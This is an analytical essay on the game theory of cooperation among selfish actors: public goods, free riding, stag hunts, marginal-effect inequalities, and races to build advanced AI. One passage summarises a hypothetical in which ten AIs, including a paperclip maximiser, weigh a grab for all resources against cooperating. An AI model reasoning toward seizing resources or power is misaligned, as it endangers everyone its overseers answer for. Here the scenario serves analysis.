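# Would Selfish Actors Cooperate When the Shared Payoff Dwarfs the Private Prize?

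## The argument and the test it has to pass

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Much of it concerns cooperation among selfish actors, and its best-known results show that such actors often fail to bring about an outcome they would all prefer. Some writers have argued that there is an important exception. They say that even a purely selfish actor should cooperate when a good outcome for everyone would be worth vastly more to it than anything it could win by competing.

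The actor may be a person, a firm or a state. It is selfish if it counts only its own benefit, however large the benefit to others. The *shared outcome* is the good result that everyone enjoys if it comes about, whether or not they helped, and G stands for its value to one actor. The *private prize*, w, is what that actor expects to gain by competing instead of cooperating, leaving aside any effect on the shared outcome. (It includes whatever money or effort the actor saves by not helping.) The argument then runs:

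1. The shared outcome is worth far more to the actor than the private prize. That is, G is much larger than w.
2. If the actor cooperates, the shared outcome becomes more likely.
3. So an actor that counts only its own benefit will cooperate.

The argument is appealing mostly because it doesn't rely on altruism at any step. If it works, nobody has to persuade a ruthless company or an indifferent government to care about strangers, only show them where their own interest lies. But as it stands, the conclusion does not follow. "Far more" and "more likely" are both vague, and a very large benefit multiplied by a very small change in its probability can be worth less than a modest prize that is readily available.

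### Where the argument comes from

Much of the writing on this question is about advanced AI. In *Selfish reasons for FAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, snarles (2011) assumed that "friendly AI" was the best goal for researchers who cared about the future of all humanity. Snarles asked for arguments about whether it was also the best goal for researchers with only selfish aims, such as personal status, curiosity and the well-being of their loved ones. The reason given was that all researchers are selfish to some extent, and it may be unwise to ignore those who are not perfectly altruistic.

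In a comment under the post, snarles sketched a partial answer that depended on who would control the technology. If the organisation behind the research team took it over at once, or if it spread across the world, the researchers would have little say in its use. They might instead keep exclusive control for a short while. That could be extremely rewarding, but it seemed implausible to snarles unless the team could agree on a way to enforce coordination. The comment ended with nine conditions that would make friendly AI more attractive to a selfish researcher, including that unfriendly AI is hard to control, that the technology is hard to protect from theft, and that exclusive control would not benefit the researchers much anyway. Several of the nine are in effect reasons why w might be small. None of them concerns how much one researcher's choice would change the kind of AI the world ends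 up with, and the argument needs that.

Friendly AI, as snarles defined it, meant any AI of near-human ability that understands human values, including one that understood the values of a single person. Another commenter, timtyler, objected that one person's preferences may involve harming other people. The objection is serious for the present question because the outcome is shared only if the AI serves everybody. An AI that serves only its maker is a private prize, and a selfish researcher might well prefer to be the maker.

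The engineer Eric Drexler put forward a more general version in a 2018 talk at EA Global London and again in the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). He argued that if resources were about to grow a thousandfold, taking nearly all of them would be worth little more than taking a fair share. Nick Bostrom had already touched on the idea in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 28*, he gave prudential as well as moral reasons for dividing the gains from AI equitably. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race to build AI at least as capable as the best humans in all areas is in no actor's self-interest, including the likely winner's.

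### Public goods and free riders

The structure is much older than AI. Economists call a shared outcome of this sort a public good, meaning that one person's use of it does not diminish anyone else's and nobody can keep other people from enjoying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob pays for a streetlight and cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. A good can have one of these properties without the other. Anyone may fish in the open sea, but every catch leaves fewer fish for the rest. A cinema can turn people away at the door, even though one viewer does not use up the film. Whether people can be excluded matters here because someone who can be shut out has a reason to pay that Sally lacks.

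If Sally lets Bob pay, she is a free rider, because she enjoys a public good without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which members of a group have an incentive to do this: each member's benefit depends mainly on how much the others contribute, contributing is likely to cost a member more than they get back from it, and one member's decision has little effect on how much the others give. A member can then reason that it is better to keep the money either way, because if the others produce the good, it will be available for free, and if they don't, one more contribution won't produce it.

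David Hume observed in 1739–40 that cooperation depends on the number of people involved. Two neighbours who own a meadow in common can agree to drain it, he wrote, because each sees that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part. A thousand owners cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Even if the drained meadow is worth as much to each of the thousand owners as to each of the two, the project depends less on any one owner's share of the digging.

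### Two games

When two players each choose whether to cooperate or compete, game theorists describe the outcomes with four payoffs. R is what a player gets if both cooperate, T is what it gets if it competes while the other cooperates, P is what it gets if both compete, and S is what it gets if it cooperates while the other competes. (The letters stand for reward, temptation, punishment and sucker; much of the literature uses "defect" instead of "compete".) A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

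The *prisoner's dilemma* is the game in which T is above R, R above P, and P above S. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The same structure appears when two people consider paying for a public good. Suppose that a radio station costs 150 to set up and would be worth 100 to Bob and 100 to Sally. If both contribute, they split the cost and each comes out 25 ahead. If only one contributes, that person pays the whole 150 and ends up 50 down, while the other has the station for nothing. Bob's payoff comes first in each cell:

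| | Sally contributes | Sally does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob contributes** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **Bob does not** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

Bob does better by holding back whether Sally contributes (100 against 25) or not (0 against −50). The same is true for Sally, so holding back is the dominant strategy for both. In the only Nash equilibrium, neither contributes, there is no station, and each gets 0, although each would get 25 if both contributed.

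This result depends only on the order of the four payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that in the basic game the payoffs rank the outcomes but don't measure how much better one is than another. If we multiply every number in the table by a million, joint payment brings each player 25 million, but holding back is still dominant. This is awkward for an argument that rests on the size of the shared outcome. A large G helps only if it changes the order, by lifting R above T or S above P.

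In the *stag hunt* the order does change. R is above T, but P is still above S, so that cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and competing is best if the other competes. The story comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either of them can go off after hares alone:

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
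| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hunters go after the stag and one in which both go after hares, and both hunters prefer the first. A hunter who is certain that his partner will stay with the stag has no reason to leave, but he may not be certain. In the notation above, G is 4 and w is 3, and the shared outcome needs both players. Even if the stag were worth 3,000, a thousand times as much as a hare, a hunter who waited for it while his partner went after hares would come home with nothing.

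Disagreements are often about which of these games describes a given situation. For example, the view that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject treats the race for advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma, while *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) argues that it becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster is high enough.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

With this vocabulary it is possible to separate several things that someone might mean by saying that cooperation is in a selfish actor's interest:

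- The actor prefers universal cooperation to universal competition (R is above P).
- The actor prefers universal cooperation to winning, where winning means getting the private prize without the shared outcome (G is above w).
- The actor should cooperate if the others do (R is above T).
- The actor should cooperate whatever the others do (R is above T, and S is above P).

The two preferences do not entail either of the two recommendations. Suppose a group has 10,000 members, and each member who cooperates raises the probability of the shared outcome by one ten-thousandth, so that it is certain if all of them cooperate and impossible if none do. The private prize is worth 1 to each member and the shared outcome 1,000. If everyone cooperates, each gets 1,000; if everyone competes, each gets 1. Every member far prefers universal cooperation both to universal competition and to the private prize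 alone. But one member's cooperation adds only 1,000/10,000, or 0.1, to that member's own expected benefit, and it requires giving up the prize of 1. Competing is therefore better by 0.9 however many of the others cooperate, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Even a lone competitor among 9,999 cooperators can expect 999.9 from their efforts plus the prize, for a total of 1,000.9, compared with 1,000 if it cooperated.

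The argument fails because nobody in the group faces a choice between the shared outcome and the prize. A member who competes gives up one ten-thousandth of a chance at the shared outcome and keeps everything the others contribute. The word "winning" can hide this. If winning meant taking the prize *and* enjoying the shared outcome, then preferring universal cooperation to winning would mean that R is greater than T, and the actor should cooperate when the others do. But then G being larger than w would no longer be enough to establish that preference.

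Showing that an actor should cooperate if the others do doesn't show that it should cooperate whatever they do. In the stag hunt, a player should cooperate only if the other player does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they reply that such certainty is implausible and that an actor can influence whether its opponent races. This is a much weaker claim than that restraint is a dominant strategy, and it is easier to defend.

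### The test

The loose premises can now give way to an inequality. Let p₁ be the probability of the shared outcome if the actor cooperates, and p₀ its probability if the actor competes. The actor's expected benefit is

- p₁ × G if it cooperates,
- p₀ × G + w if it competes.

Cooperating is better only if p₁ × G is greater than p₀ × G + w. Write Δp for the difference p₁ − p₀, the *marginal effect* of the actor's choice. Then a selfish actor should cooperate only if

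**Δp × G > w**

or, dividing both sides by w and by Δp (taking both to be positive),

**G/w > 1/Δp.**

The ratio of the shared payoff to the private prize, G/w, has to exceed the reciprocal of the actor's marginal effect, 1/Δp. Suppose that G/w is 1,000. If the actor's choice changes the probability of the shared outcome by 1/100, the ratio needs to be above 100, and the actor gains an expected 10w by giving up w. At a marginal effect of 1/1,000, the expected gain equals what the actor gives up. At 1/10,000 it is only a tenth of that, and G would have to be more than ten times as large to make cooperating the better choice. When Δp is zero, because the actor is sure that the others will succeed without its help or fail even with it, no finite G is enough.

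The calculation gives the right answer in both two-player games. If a hunter's partner is after the stag, Δp is 1 and 4 is more than 3, so he should stay. If the partner is after hares, Δp is 0, so he should leave. In Bob's case, the cost of cooperating varies as well as Δp. If Sally contributes, the station goes ahead with or without him, so Δp is 0 and he saves 75 by holding back. If she doesn't, the station depends on him, so Δp is 1, but he would pay 150 for something worth 100.

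Because Δp can vary with what other people do, the same selfish person can have good reason to contribute in one setting and free ride in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free riding contrasts two cases. When millions of taxpayers support a police force, one of them may have an incentive to enjoy its protection without paying. Where there are no police, the same person might gain by joining a local vigilante group. Safety need not be worth more to them in the second case. The contrast also shows that free riding can occur outside the prisoner's dilemma, since withholding a contribution is not always the best choice.

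The inequality compares expected values, so G and w must be on a scale that reflects how much the actor cares about gains of that size, and money is often a poor scale. The values must also be the actor's own estimates. A government that thinks its restraint makes no difference will not restrain itself because an outside analyst has calculated that it does. The inequality shows what a selfish actor has reason to do, which does not fully predict what people will do. As the entry on free riding notes, people who misjudge their situation may withhold even where a well-informed and perfectly rational egoist would contribute, and most people are not pure egoists.

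To apply the test to a real actor, we need to know how much it values the shared outcome and the private prize, and whether a ratio like 1,000 is ever realistic. We also need to estimate Δp, which may be large for one of two neighbours and tiny for one of a million voters. Δp usually depends on what the others will do, so the estimate must include the actor's beliefs about them. We can then check in experiments whether people choose as the inequality implies. Where cooperation fails the test, we can ask which arrangements, such as penalties or agreements that take effect only if enough parties join, would change w or Δp enough to reverse the answer. A race between developers of advanced AI raises all of these questions, and people disagree about nearly every number in it.

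## Valuing the shared outcome and the private prize

Both G and w are differences, so each depends on what the actor would otherwise have. Each also depends on how quickly further gains lose value as the actor gets richer, and that rate matters more than the size of the gains.

### A thousandfold pie

Drexler begins with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so that one can gain only what the other loses. Moderate growth does little to reduce this conflict. If each starts with 0.5, the stock grows by half, and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up with 0.15. After thousandfold growth, a party with only 10% has 100, two hundred times its starting amount. The difference between a reasonable share and nearly everything is then small compared with the gain both could enjoy. Trying to take everything also provokes resistance. Drexler argues that this risk gives the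 attempt a negative expected value, so an actor does better to aim for a division that the others will regard as reasonably fair.

He measures *utility*, the economist's term for how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it, on a logarithmic scale. Every doubling on this scale is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes in a footnote that most people don't feel that way. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling it than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. The paper takes this to mean that the value of a gain depends on the position from which a person views it. It adds that the argument works only if actors face, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion, because they would see a series of small decisions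 differently.

### What the gamble is worth

We can check the argument with a simple gamble. Suppose Sally and Bob each hold half of a pie of size 1, which is about to grow to 1,000. Sally can accept half of the new pie or gamble on taking 90% of it. If the gamble fails, conflict with Bob wipes out her share of the growth and leaves her with the 0.5 she started with. How likely must success be for the gamble to be worth taking?

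If her utility is linear, meaning that she values every unit of pie equally, she should give up a certain 500 for a chance of 900 if that chance is above 0.56 (499.5/899.5). If her utility is logarithmic, the break-even chance is log 1,000 divided by log 1,800, or 0.92, because half of the new pie is 1,000 times her initial holding and 90% is 1,800 times. If her wants can be satisfied, her utility might be x/(x + 1), where x is her multiple of what she has now. This is 0.5 today and 0.999 when she is 1,000 times richer, and it never reaches 1. She then needs a success chance above 0.999.

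So far this supports Drexler's conclusion. But it depends on what happens to the loser. If a failed gamble still leaves Sally with 10% of the pie, logarithmic utility gives a break-even chance of 0.73 for a pie of 1,000, and it gives 0.73 for the original pie of 1 as well. Multiplying the pie by 1,000 adds the same amount, log 1,000, to the utility of winning, losing and accepting half, so the comparison between them does not change. The table gives the break-even chance in each case, with growth of 50% for comparison:

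| Sally's utility | Loser returns to start, pie of 1.5 | Loser returns to start, pie of 1,000 | Loser gets 10%, pie of 1.5 | Loser gets 10%, pie of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Bounded, x/(x + 1) | 0.44 | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Growth alone does not remove the motive to grab, but it weakens that motive if a failed grab forfeits the growth or if the actor's wants can be satisfied. In the bottom right-hand corner, the chance stays at about 0.90 however large the pie becomes, but the stakes shrink to almost nothing. With a pie of 1,000, the difference between winning and losing is worth 0.004 to Sally on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference between getting 90% of the pie and getting half is worth 0.0004. She should not attempt an otherwise certain grab if it carries a one-in-2,000 chance of destroying everything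 she has.

Drexler finds it reassuring that greed is risky and that, after so much growth, even the party with the small share is far ahead of where it began. These two points are in some tension, because the better off the losers are, the less an actor risks by being greedy, unless the fighting itself destroys what everyone hoped to share. Drexler mentions that possibility, and his argument depends heavily on it.

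The same figures give the ratio in the test, G/w. If the shared outcome G is the growth with an equal division, and the private prize w is the extra 40% of the pie, the ratio is about 1.25 with linear utility, 12 with logarithmic utility and 1,100 with bounded utility. A thousandfold pie therefore does not by itself produce a ratio near 1,000. With logarithmic utility, the extra share is worth the same whether or not the growth happens, so Sally should give it up only if doing so raises the probability of the growth by more than about a twelfth.

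The assumption of a single decision also matters. A thousandfold expansion is roughly ten doublings. If Sally looked only one doubling ahead, and a failed gamble cost her only that doubling, then with logarithmic utility she would need a success chance of 0.54 instead of 0.92. An actor who saw the expansion coming a year at a time might fight at every stage over gains that it would share peacefully if it saw them all at once. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* accordingly makes its case conditional on people understanding these prospects in advance.

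Some actors always want more. The LessWrong post *Defect or Cooperate* (2018) imagines ten similarly powerful AIs on the internet, one of which wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. It can cooperate, hoping to get a tenth of everything, or try to take it all. It gets nothing if its own attempt fails or if it cooperates and another AI's attempt succeeds. The solar system is worth about 10³⁰ "paperclip years" to it, but this number multiplies the expected payoff of both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. The AI should cooperate if the chance that cooperation holds is at least ten times the chance that its own attempt would succeed.

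If the other nine can stop a defector 99% of the time, those chances are about 0.99 and 0.01, and cooperating is clearly better. At 90% they are 0.9 and 0.1, which falls just short of the tenfold ratio, and a grab might be worth trying. At 50%, every AI whose values allowed it would grab immediately. All of the restraint comes from the other nine's ability to defeat a defector. According to the post, its calculation is pessimistic in one respect, since the same resources might serve the aims of several AIs, so each could get more than a tenth by cooperating.

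### Larger prizes and harder fighting

The gamble takes Sally's chance of success as given. In practice she could improve it by spending more on the fight, and so could Bob. Gordon Tullock introduced the standard model of such a contest in 1980. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014), in *Strategically equivalent contests*, set it out for two players and a prize worth W. If they spend x and y, the first player wins with probability x/(x + y), and its expected payoff is

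W × x/(x + y) − x.

Each side gains by spending more until the next dollar adds only a dollar to its expected prize, which happens when W × y/(x + y)² = 1. For two identical players, x equals y, so x = W/4. Each side spends a quarter of the prize's value, and together they spend half. Each has an expected net gain of W/4, compared with W/2 if they had divided the prize peacefully.

Peace is not an equilibrium under this rule, because if neither side spent anything, either could win outright with the smallest outlay. If the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two outlays instead of their ratio, mutual peace can be an equilibrium. When the loser also receives something, worth L, each side spends (W − L)/4, so spending depends only on the gap between the two prizes. With 900 for the winner and 100 for the loser, Sally and Bob would each spend 200 and expect to finish with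 300. With the original pie of 1, they would each have spent 0.2 and expected to finish with 0.3, so spending has grown in proportion to the pie.

This is a fair objection to anyone who expects abundance to bring peace automatically, but it depends on how the players value the prizes. Chowdhury and Sheremeta assume that the players are risk neutral, which amounts to linear utility, and they say that the solution depends on this assumption. Suppose instead that we measure both the prizes and the hardship of fighting in units of utility. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between 90% and 10% is the same before and after the growth, so the players fight as hard as before. On the bounded scale, the gap falls from 0.48 to 0.004, and effort falls to less than a hundredth of its earlier level.

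A generous share for the loser has two opposite effects. It narrows the gap between winning and losing, which makes any fight less intense and is one reason an advance agreement to share the prize can help. But it also means an actor loses less if a grab for the prize fails, so the actor has less reason to hold back.

### Rank, power and safety

Some things people want do not grow when the total does. A *positional good* is one whose value to a person depends on having more of it than others have. If Sally cares only about her share of the total, half of 1,000 is worth as much to her as half of 1, so G is zero and no amount of growth gives her a reason to cooperate.

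Drexler replies that a much richer world could leave the ranking as it is. The billionaires would remain on top and build starships, and the global poor would remain at the bottom with only orbital spacecraft. This should satisfy people who want to keep their place, and they will often have the most influence over whether the plan goes ahead. But it offers nothing to someone who wants to move up, and rivals for first place are likely to include at least one such person.

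Power over other people is harder still, and *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that it remains a problem. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that people's desire for power also diminishes as they gain more of it. They write that most people would much rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of having none. That seems right for most people, but it is less obviously right for the heads of states and large companies, who would be making the decision and have generally worked hard to gain power over others.

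An actor may also want the larger share for reasons other than status, because it fears what a rival with 90% of the world's resources would do to it. The essay claims that stable defence is possible even when resources are very unequal, so that one side's wealth need not threaten the other, but it leaves the case for this to further work. In his talk Drexler referred to "inherently defensive systems" that could end the *security dilemma*, in which each side builds weapons for its own defence and the other side sees them as a threat. If he is right, satiable actors have little left to fight over. Otherwise, w has to include the value of not being at a rival's mercy, which increases when the rival can build a thousand times more.

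### Whose good outcome?

Sally and Bob want the same things, but rival governments or companies may disagree about what a good future would look like, so one side's success can be very bad for the other. This is a particular worry with advanced AI, which might serve only its makers. Before we can assign a value to G, we have to know whether it's true that everyone enjoys it.

The optimistic view is that rivals' ideal futures would differ only in minor ways. If machines could produce almost anything, leaders would need very little kindness to provide for the rest of humanity. Those who had won control would also no longer need to fear losing it. On this view, leaders become ruthless because they are in constant danger of defeat while they pursue power, so they would probably soften once that danger had passed.

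Bostrom and colleagues write that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, giving every person alive an annual income of $40,000 would cost only 5% of output. They argue that it might matter little whether a rich enough state gave away 0.1%, 1% or 10% of its income, as long as it gave away something.

Pessimists reply that some winners would want revenge, enjoy cruelty, or sincerely impose a religion or ideology that most people hate. They point out that most governments in history have had visions of the ideal society that would have been hell for a great many people. Even winners without malice could easily forget about people they didn't need and who had no way of reminding them, and winners who lived a very strange new kind of life might gradually stop caring whether those people existed. Before anyone had won, a state that believed a rival was about to gain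 permanent control over it might well use force first.

I don't think either side has much evidence about how people behave with unlimited wealth and complete safety, since nobody has ever had them.

A purely selfish winner, though, would by definition give away nothing unless it gained by doing so. The optimists are relying on most real winners being slightly less selfish than that. An actor that expects to be at the mercy of a purely selfish rival cannot count the rival's success as a shared outcome. Models of races between AI developers allow for this with a number called enmity, which measures how much worse a rival's success is than one's own.

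Even the pessimists agree that nobody gains from a catastrophe that kills everyone, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Some of them conclude that rivals could cooperate to prevent one, for example by banning the most dangerous research, although they could not agree on what to build instead. Preventing catastrophe is a smaller shared outcome than utopia, but rivals can value it without liking each other's plans.

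### What arrives in time

A selfish actor will not count benefits that arrive after its death. At 3.5% a year, the rate at which the world economy has typically grown, a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years. At 10% a year, which would be extraordinary, it still takes more than 70, so many of the people who decide whether to cooperate would live to see only part of the expansion.

They might also find that the part they saw was worth surprisingly little. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should keep using an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but also has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He stresses that the risk figure is made up. The number of people cancels out of his calculation, so it applies to a single selfish person as well as to a whole society. He puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption.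 This multiple rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Using the AI is worthwhile until the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is ten.

With logarithmic utility, the multiple reaches ten only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, by which time the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. But with a standard utility curve that has a ceiling, a 57% rise in consumption is enough, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should not use the AI at all under either curve.

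The bounded curve implies so much caution because it limits how much utility wealth can add. If current consumption is 1 and the utility of being dead is 0, Jones's curve is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. An average American then has a utility of 6, and infinite wealth would raise it to 7, a gain worth one sixth of what she already has by being alive.

This makes it harder for satiable wants to rescue the argument, because they shrink the material part of the shared outcome as well as the private prize. For a comfortable person with satiable wants, nearly all of G must come from something other than money, mainly from staying alive. Jones treats longer life as the main exception to his cautious conclusion, since it offsets the risk of death in the same units. The poor have more to gain from consumption, and he expects them to accept larger risks for it.

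Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through that exception, considering only people alive now. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would hold their risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch it immediately or never, launching gives them more expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is a little more than 40. The figure depends heavily on the medical assumption. If success added only 20 years, launching would give them more expected years only if the risk were below one in three.

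A life of 1,400 years makes G very large, even for somebody who has no use for more money. Such a person may still have reason not to cooperate, because cooperation between AI developers often means going more slowly. Bostrom's models treat the chance of dying as constant from year to year before superintelligence arrives. A person with 40 expected years left would then have about a 12% chance of dying during a five-year delay, and someone with 10 expected years about a 39% chance. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to prefer an earlier launch than people who are already doing well. A selfish head of state aged 75 may refuse to wait because they value the shared outcome enormously and could die before it arrives.

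*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. An actor that counts only its own life leaves out everyone who might be born later, so extinction is a much smaller loss to it.

The same selfish reasoning can also support restraint. When Bostrom considers a choice of dates instead of only now or never, waiting is often worthwhile if safety research is making progress, though usually for months or a few years rather than decades. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that the race towards superintelligence may kill him before he is 65. He and Bostrom both care about what existing people stand to lose, and anyone who shares that concern has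 to estimate how large the risk is and how quickly more time would reduce it. A bigger G does not settle this, since it increases the loss from both failure and delay.

### Who collects the prize

Describing what a state or a firm wants treats thousands or millions of people as a single actor, which can distort the values of both the shared outcome and the private prize. Avoiding a catastrophe is worth as much to each citizen of a large country as to each citizen of a small one, because a public good does not have to be divided. The private prize has to be split among the people who share it. Suppose a company would gain $1 trillion by winning a race, and one of its researchers owns a hundred-thousandth of the shares. Her part of the prize is $10 million. If she already has $10 million, her part is worth one doubling of her wealth on the logarithmic scale, but she would lose her life in a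 disaster just as the founder would.

Many people would get even less. Bostrom mentions in passing that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than citizens of other countries, and that direct participants in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. Whether the citizens would benefit depends on their government. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could allow a regime to survive without the support of the public or wider elites, and so to take a larger share of national output. A citizen of such a state might be worse off after its victory. In that case, w is negative for her and she has no selfish reason to want her side to compete.

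The people at the top are in the opposite position. They would collect most of the winnings, and if defeated they may lose their office or fortune even if most of their compatriots are unharmed. The ratio of G to w may well be high for nearly everyone a state or company represents, but much lower for the few who decide whether it competes.

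## Estimating whether one contribution changes the outcome

In the growing-pie example, Sally should cooperate only if doing so raises the probability of the shared outcome by more than 0.8 with linear utility, 0.08 with logarithmic utility, or 0.0009 with bounded utility. One of two rivals may easily raise it by 0.08, but one of many thousands of contributors may not be able to raise it by even 0.0009.

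The argument depends most on this marginal effect, because free riders enjoy the shared outcome too. In *Optimal Strategies for Reducing Existential Risk*, a LessWrong discussion about careers that might help prevent human extinction and comparable disasters, one participant lists the rewards of a good future, such as immortality. Another replies, "You'd get all that even if you did nothing to help." The next commenter concedes this and only hopes that other people will also think a slightly better chance of those benefits is worth working for.

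According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Mancur Olson showed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that many political theorists had overlooked this problem. They assumed that if a group would gain from a result, even after subtracting what its members contributed, each member would gain by contributing.

### Four ways in which contributions combine

How much one contribution matters depends on how it combines with the rest. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone puts in. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out that it may instead be the smallest individual contribution or the largest. A fourth possibility is a threshold, where contributions achieve nothing until their total reaches a certain level, and further ones add nothing.

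Suppose 101 people each choose whether to contribute, and one of them thinks each of the other 100 will contribute independently with probability q. Her marginal effect, Δp, is then easy to calculate under each rule.

- *Adding up.* Each contribution raises the probability of the shared outcome by 1/101. Δp is 0.0099 whatever the others do.
- *Reaching a threshold.* The outcome requires 51 contributors. Hers makes a difference only if exactly 50 of the others contribute, so Δp is the probability of that.
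- *The weakest link.* The outcome requires all 101. Δp is the probability that every one of the others contributes, or q¹⁰⁰.
- *The single best effort.* One contribution is enough. Δp is the probability that nobody else makes one, or (1 − q)¹⁰⁰.

| | q = 0.01 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Threshold of 51 | practically 0 | 0.08 | practically 0 |
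| Weakest link | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.37 |
| Single best effort | 0.37 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The entries marked "practically 0" are all below one in 10³⁰. If G were only three times w, that would be enough for someone to contribute in just two of these twelve cases. In one, she is nearly sure that everyone else will contribute, and every contribution is necessary. In the other, she is nearly sure that nobody else will contribute, and hers would be enough.

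Under the weakest-link rule, Δp falls sharply as the group grows. If each of Hume's two neighbours is 90% sure of the other, Δp for each is 0.9. With 100 others, each 90% reliable, it is about 0.00003. Δp also falls with group size when only the single best effort counts, because somebody else in a large group will probably do the job. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, still expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and they tested this. When every contribution is necessary, nobody can free ride because holding back destroys the good.

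The economist Scott Barrett used similar distinctions in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) to explain why countries supply some global public goods and neglect others. Defence against asteroids needs a single best effort, and at least one country is likely to find it worth paying for alone. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because one country that fails to control it can reinfect the others. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. Barrett's other two classes are *mutual restraint*, which requires countries to refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and *coordination*, which requires them to do the same thing, such as adopting a common standard for oil tankers.

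Restraint and coordination don't need a new way of calculating Δp. If one breach ruins everything, restraint is a weakest-link good, and a country's restraint matters only if all the others hold back too. If each breach does limited harm, as when one more country acquires nuclear weapons, the breaches add up. Barrett separates restraint from other kinds of effort because nobody has to finance it, but it is hard to enforce. In coordination cases, a country usually gains by joining once enough others have joined, so it has little temptation to cheat.

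*Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016), written for the research project AI Impacts, applies Barrett's classes to safe AI. Wulfsohn assumes that governments rather than companies lead the development of AI far more capable than humans, and divides the good into parts. Finding out how to give such an AI the right values and keep it under control is a single best effort, which some country would probably attempt for its own sake if there were no race. Preventing one country or faction from capturing all the benefits requires mutual restraint, and is much harder because every government that could capture them will be tempted to.

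If a good outcome needs both restraint and a technical solution, a government's marginal effect on one depends on how likely the other is. A government that expects the technology to go wrong anyway therefore has less reason to hold back. Suppose three governments could each ruin the outcome by seizing the benefits, each is 80% likely to refrain, and there is a 50% chance that somebody solves the technical problem. Each government's restraint then raises the probability of a good outcome by Δp = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, so G has to be a little more than three times w. If the chance of a technical solution is only 10%, Δp falls to 0.064 and G has to be about sixteen times w.

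The technical part is also less like asteroid defence than Wulfsohn's classification suggests. One country can deflect an asteroid for everyone, but if it discovers how to build a safe AI, another country can still ignore the discovery and build an unsafe one that endangers everyone. A single best effort is enough to produce the knowledge, but its use may depend on the weakest link.

### When a contribution is pivotal

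A contribution is *pivotal* if the shared outcome would have failed without it. In the threshold case, the probability that exactly 50 of the other 100 contribute is

C(100, 50) × q⁵⁰ × (1 − q)⁵⁰,

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways of choosing 50 people from 100, about 10²⁹. The result is very sensitive to q:

| Probability that each of the others contributes | Probability of being pivotal | G must exceed |
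|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 13 × w |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 97 × w |
| 0.2 | about 2 in 100 billion | 62 billion × w |

At 0.2, she expects about 20 other contributors and would need 50 for her own contribution to matter. The formula is symmetrical, so her contribution is just as unlikely to matter at 0.8, when she expects about 80. At 0.2 the project fails whether or not she contributes, and at 0.8 it succeeds either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as two forms of the free rider problem, one in which nobody produces the good and one in which some people produce it while others take advantage of them. A selfish actor who expects most others to contribute therefore still has a reason to hold back.

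These figures assume that she knows q exactly, which nobody does. Suppose instead that she regards every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The number of other contributors is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the probability that it is exactly 50 is 1/101, which is also her marginal effect when contributions simply add up. This is much lower than the 0.08 she would have if she knew that q was 0.5, but far higher than 2 in 100 billion.

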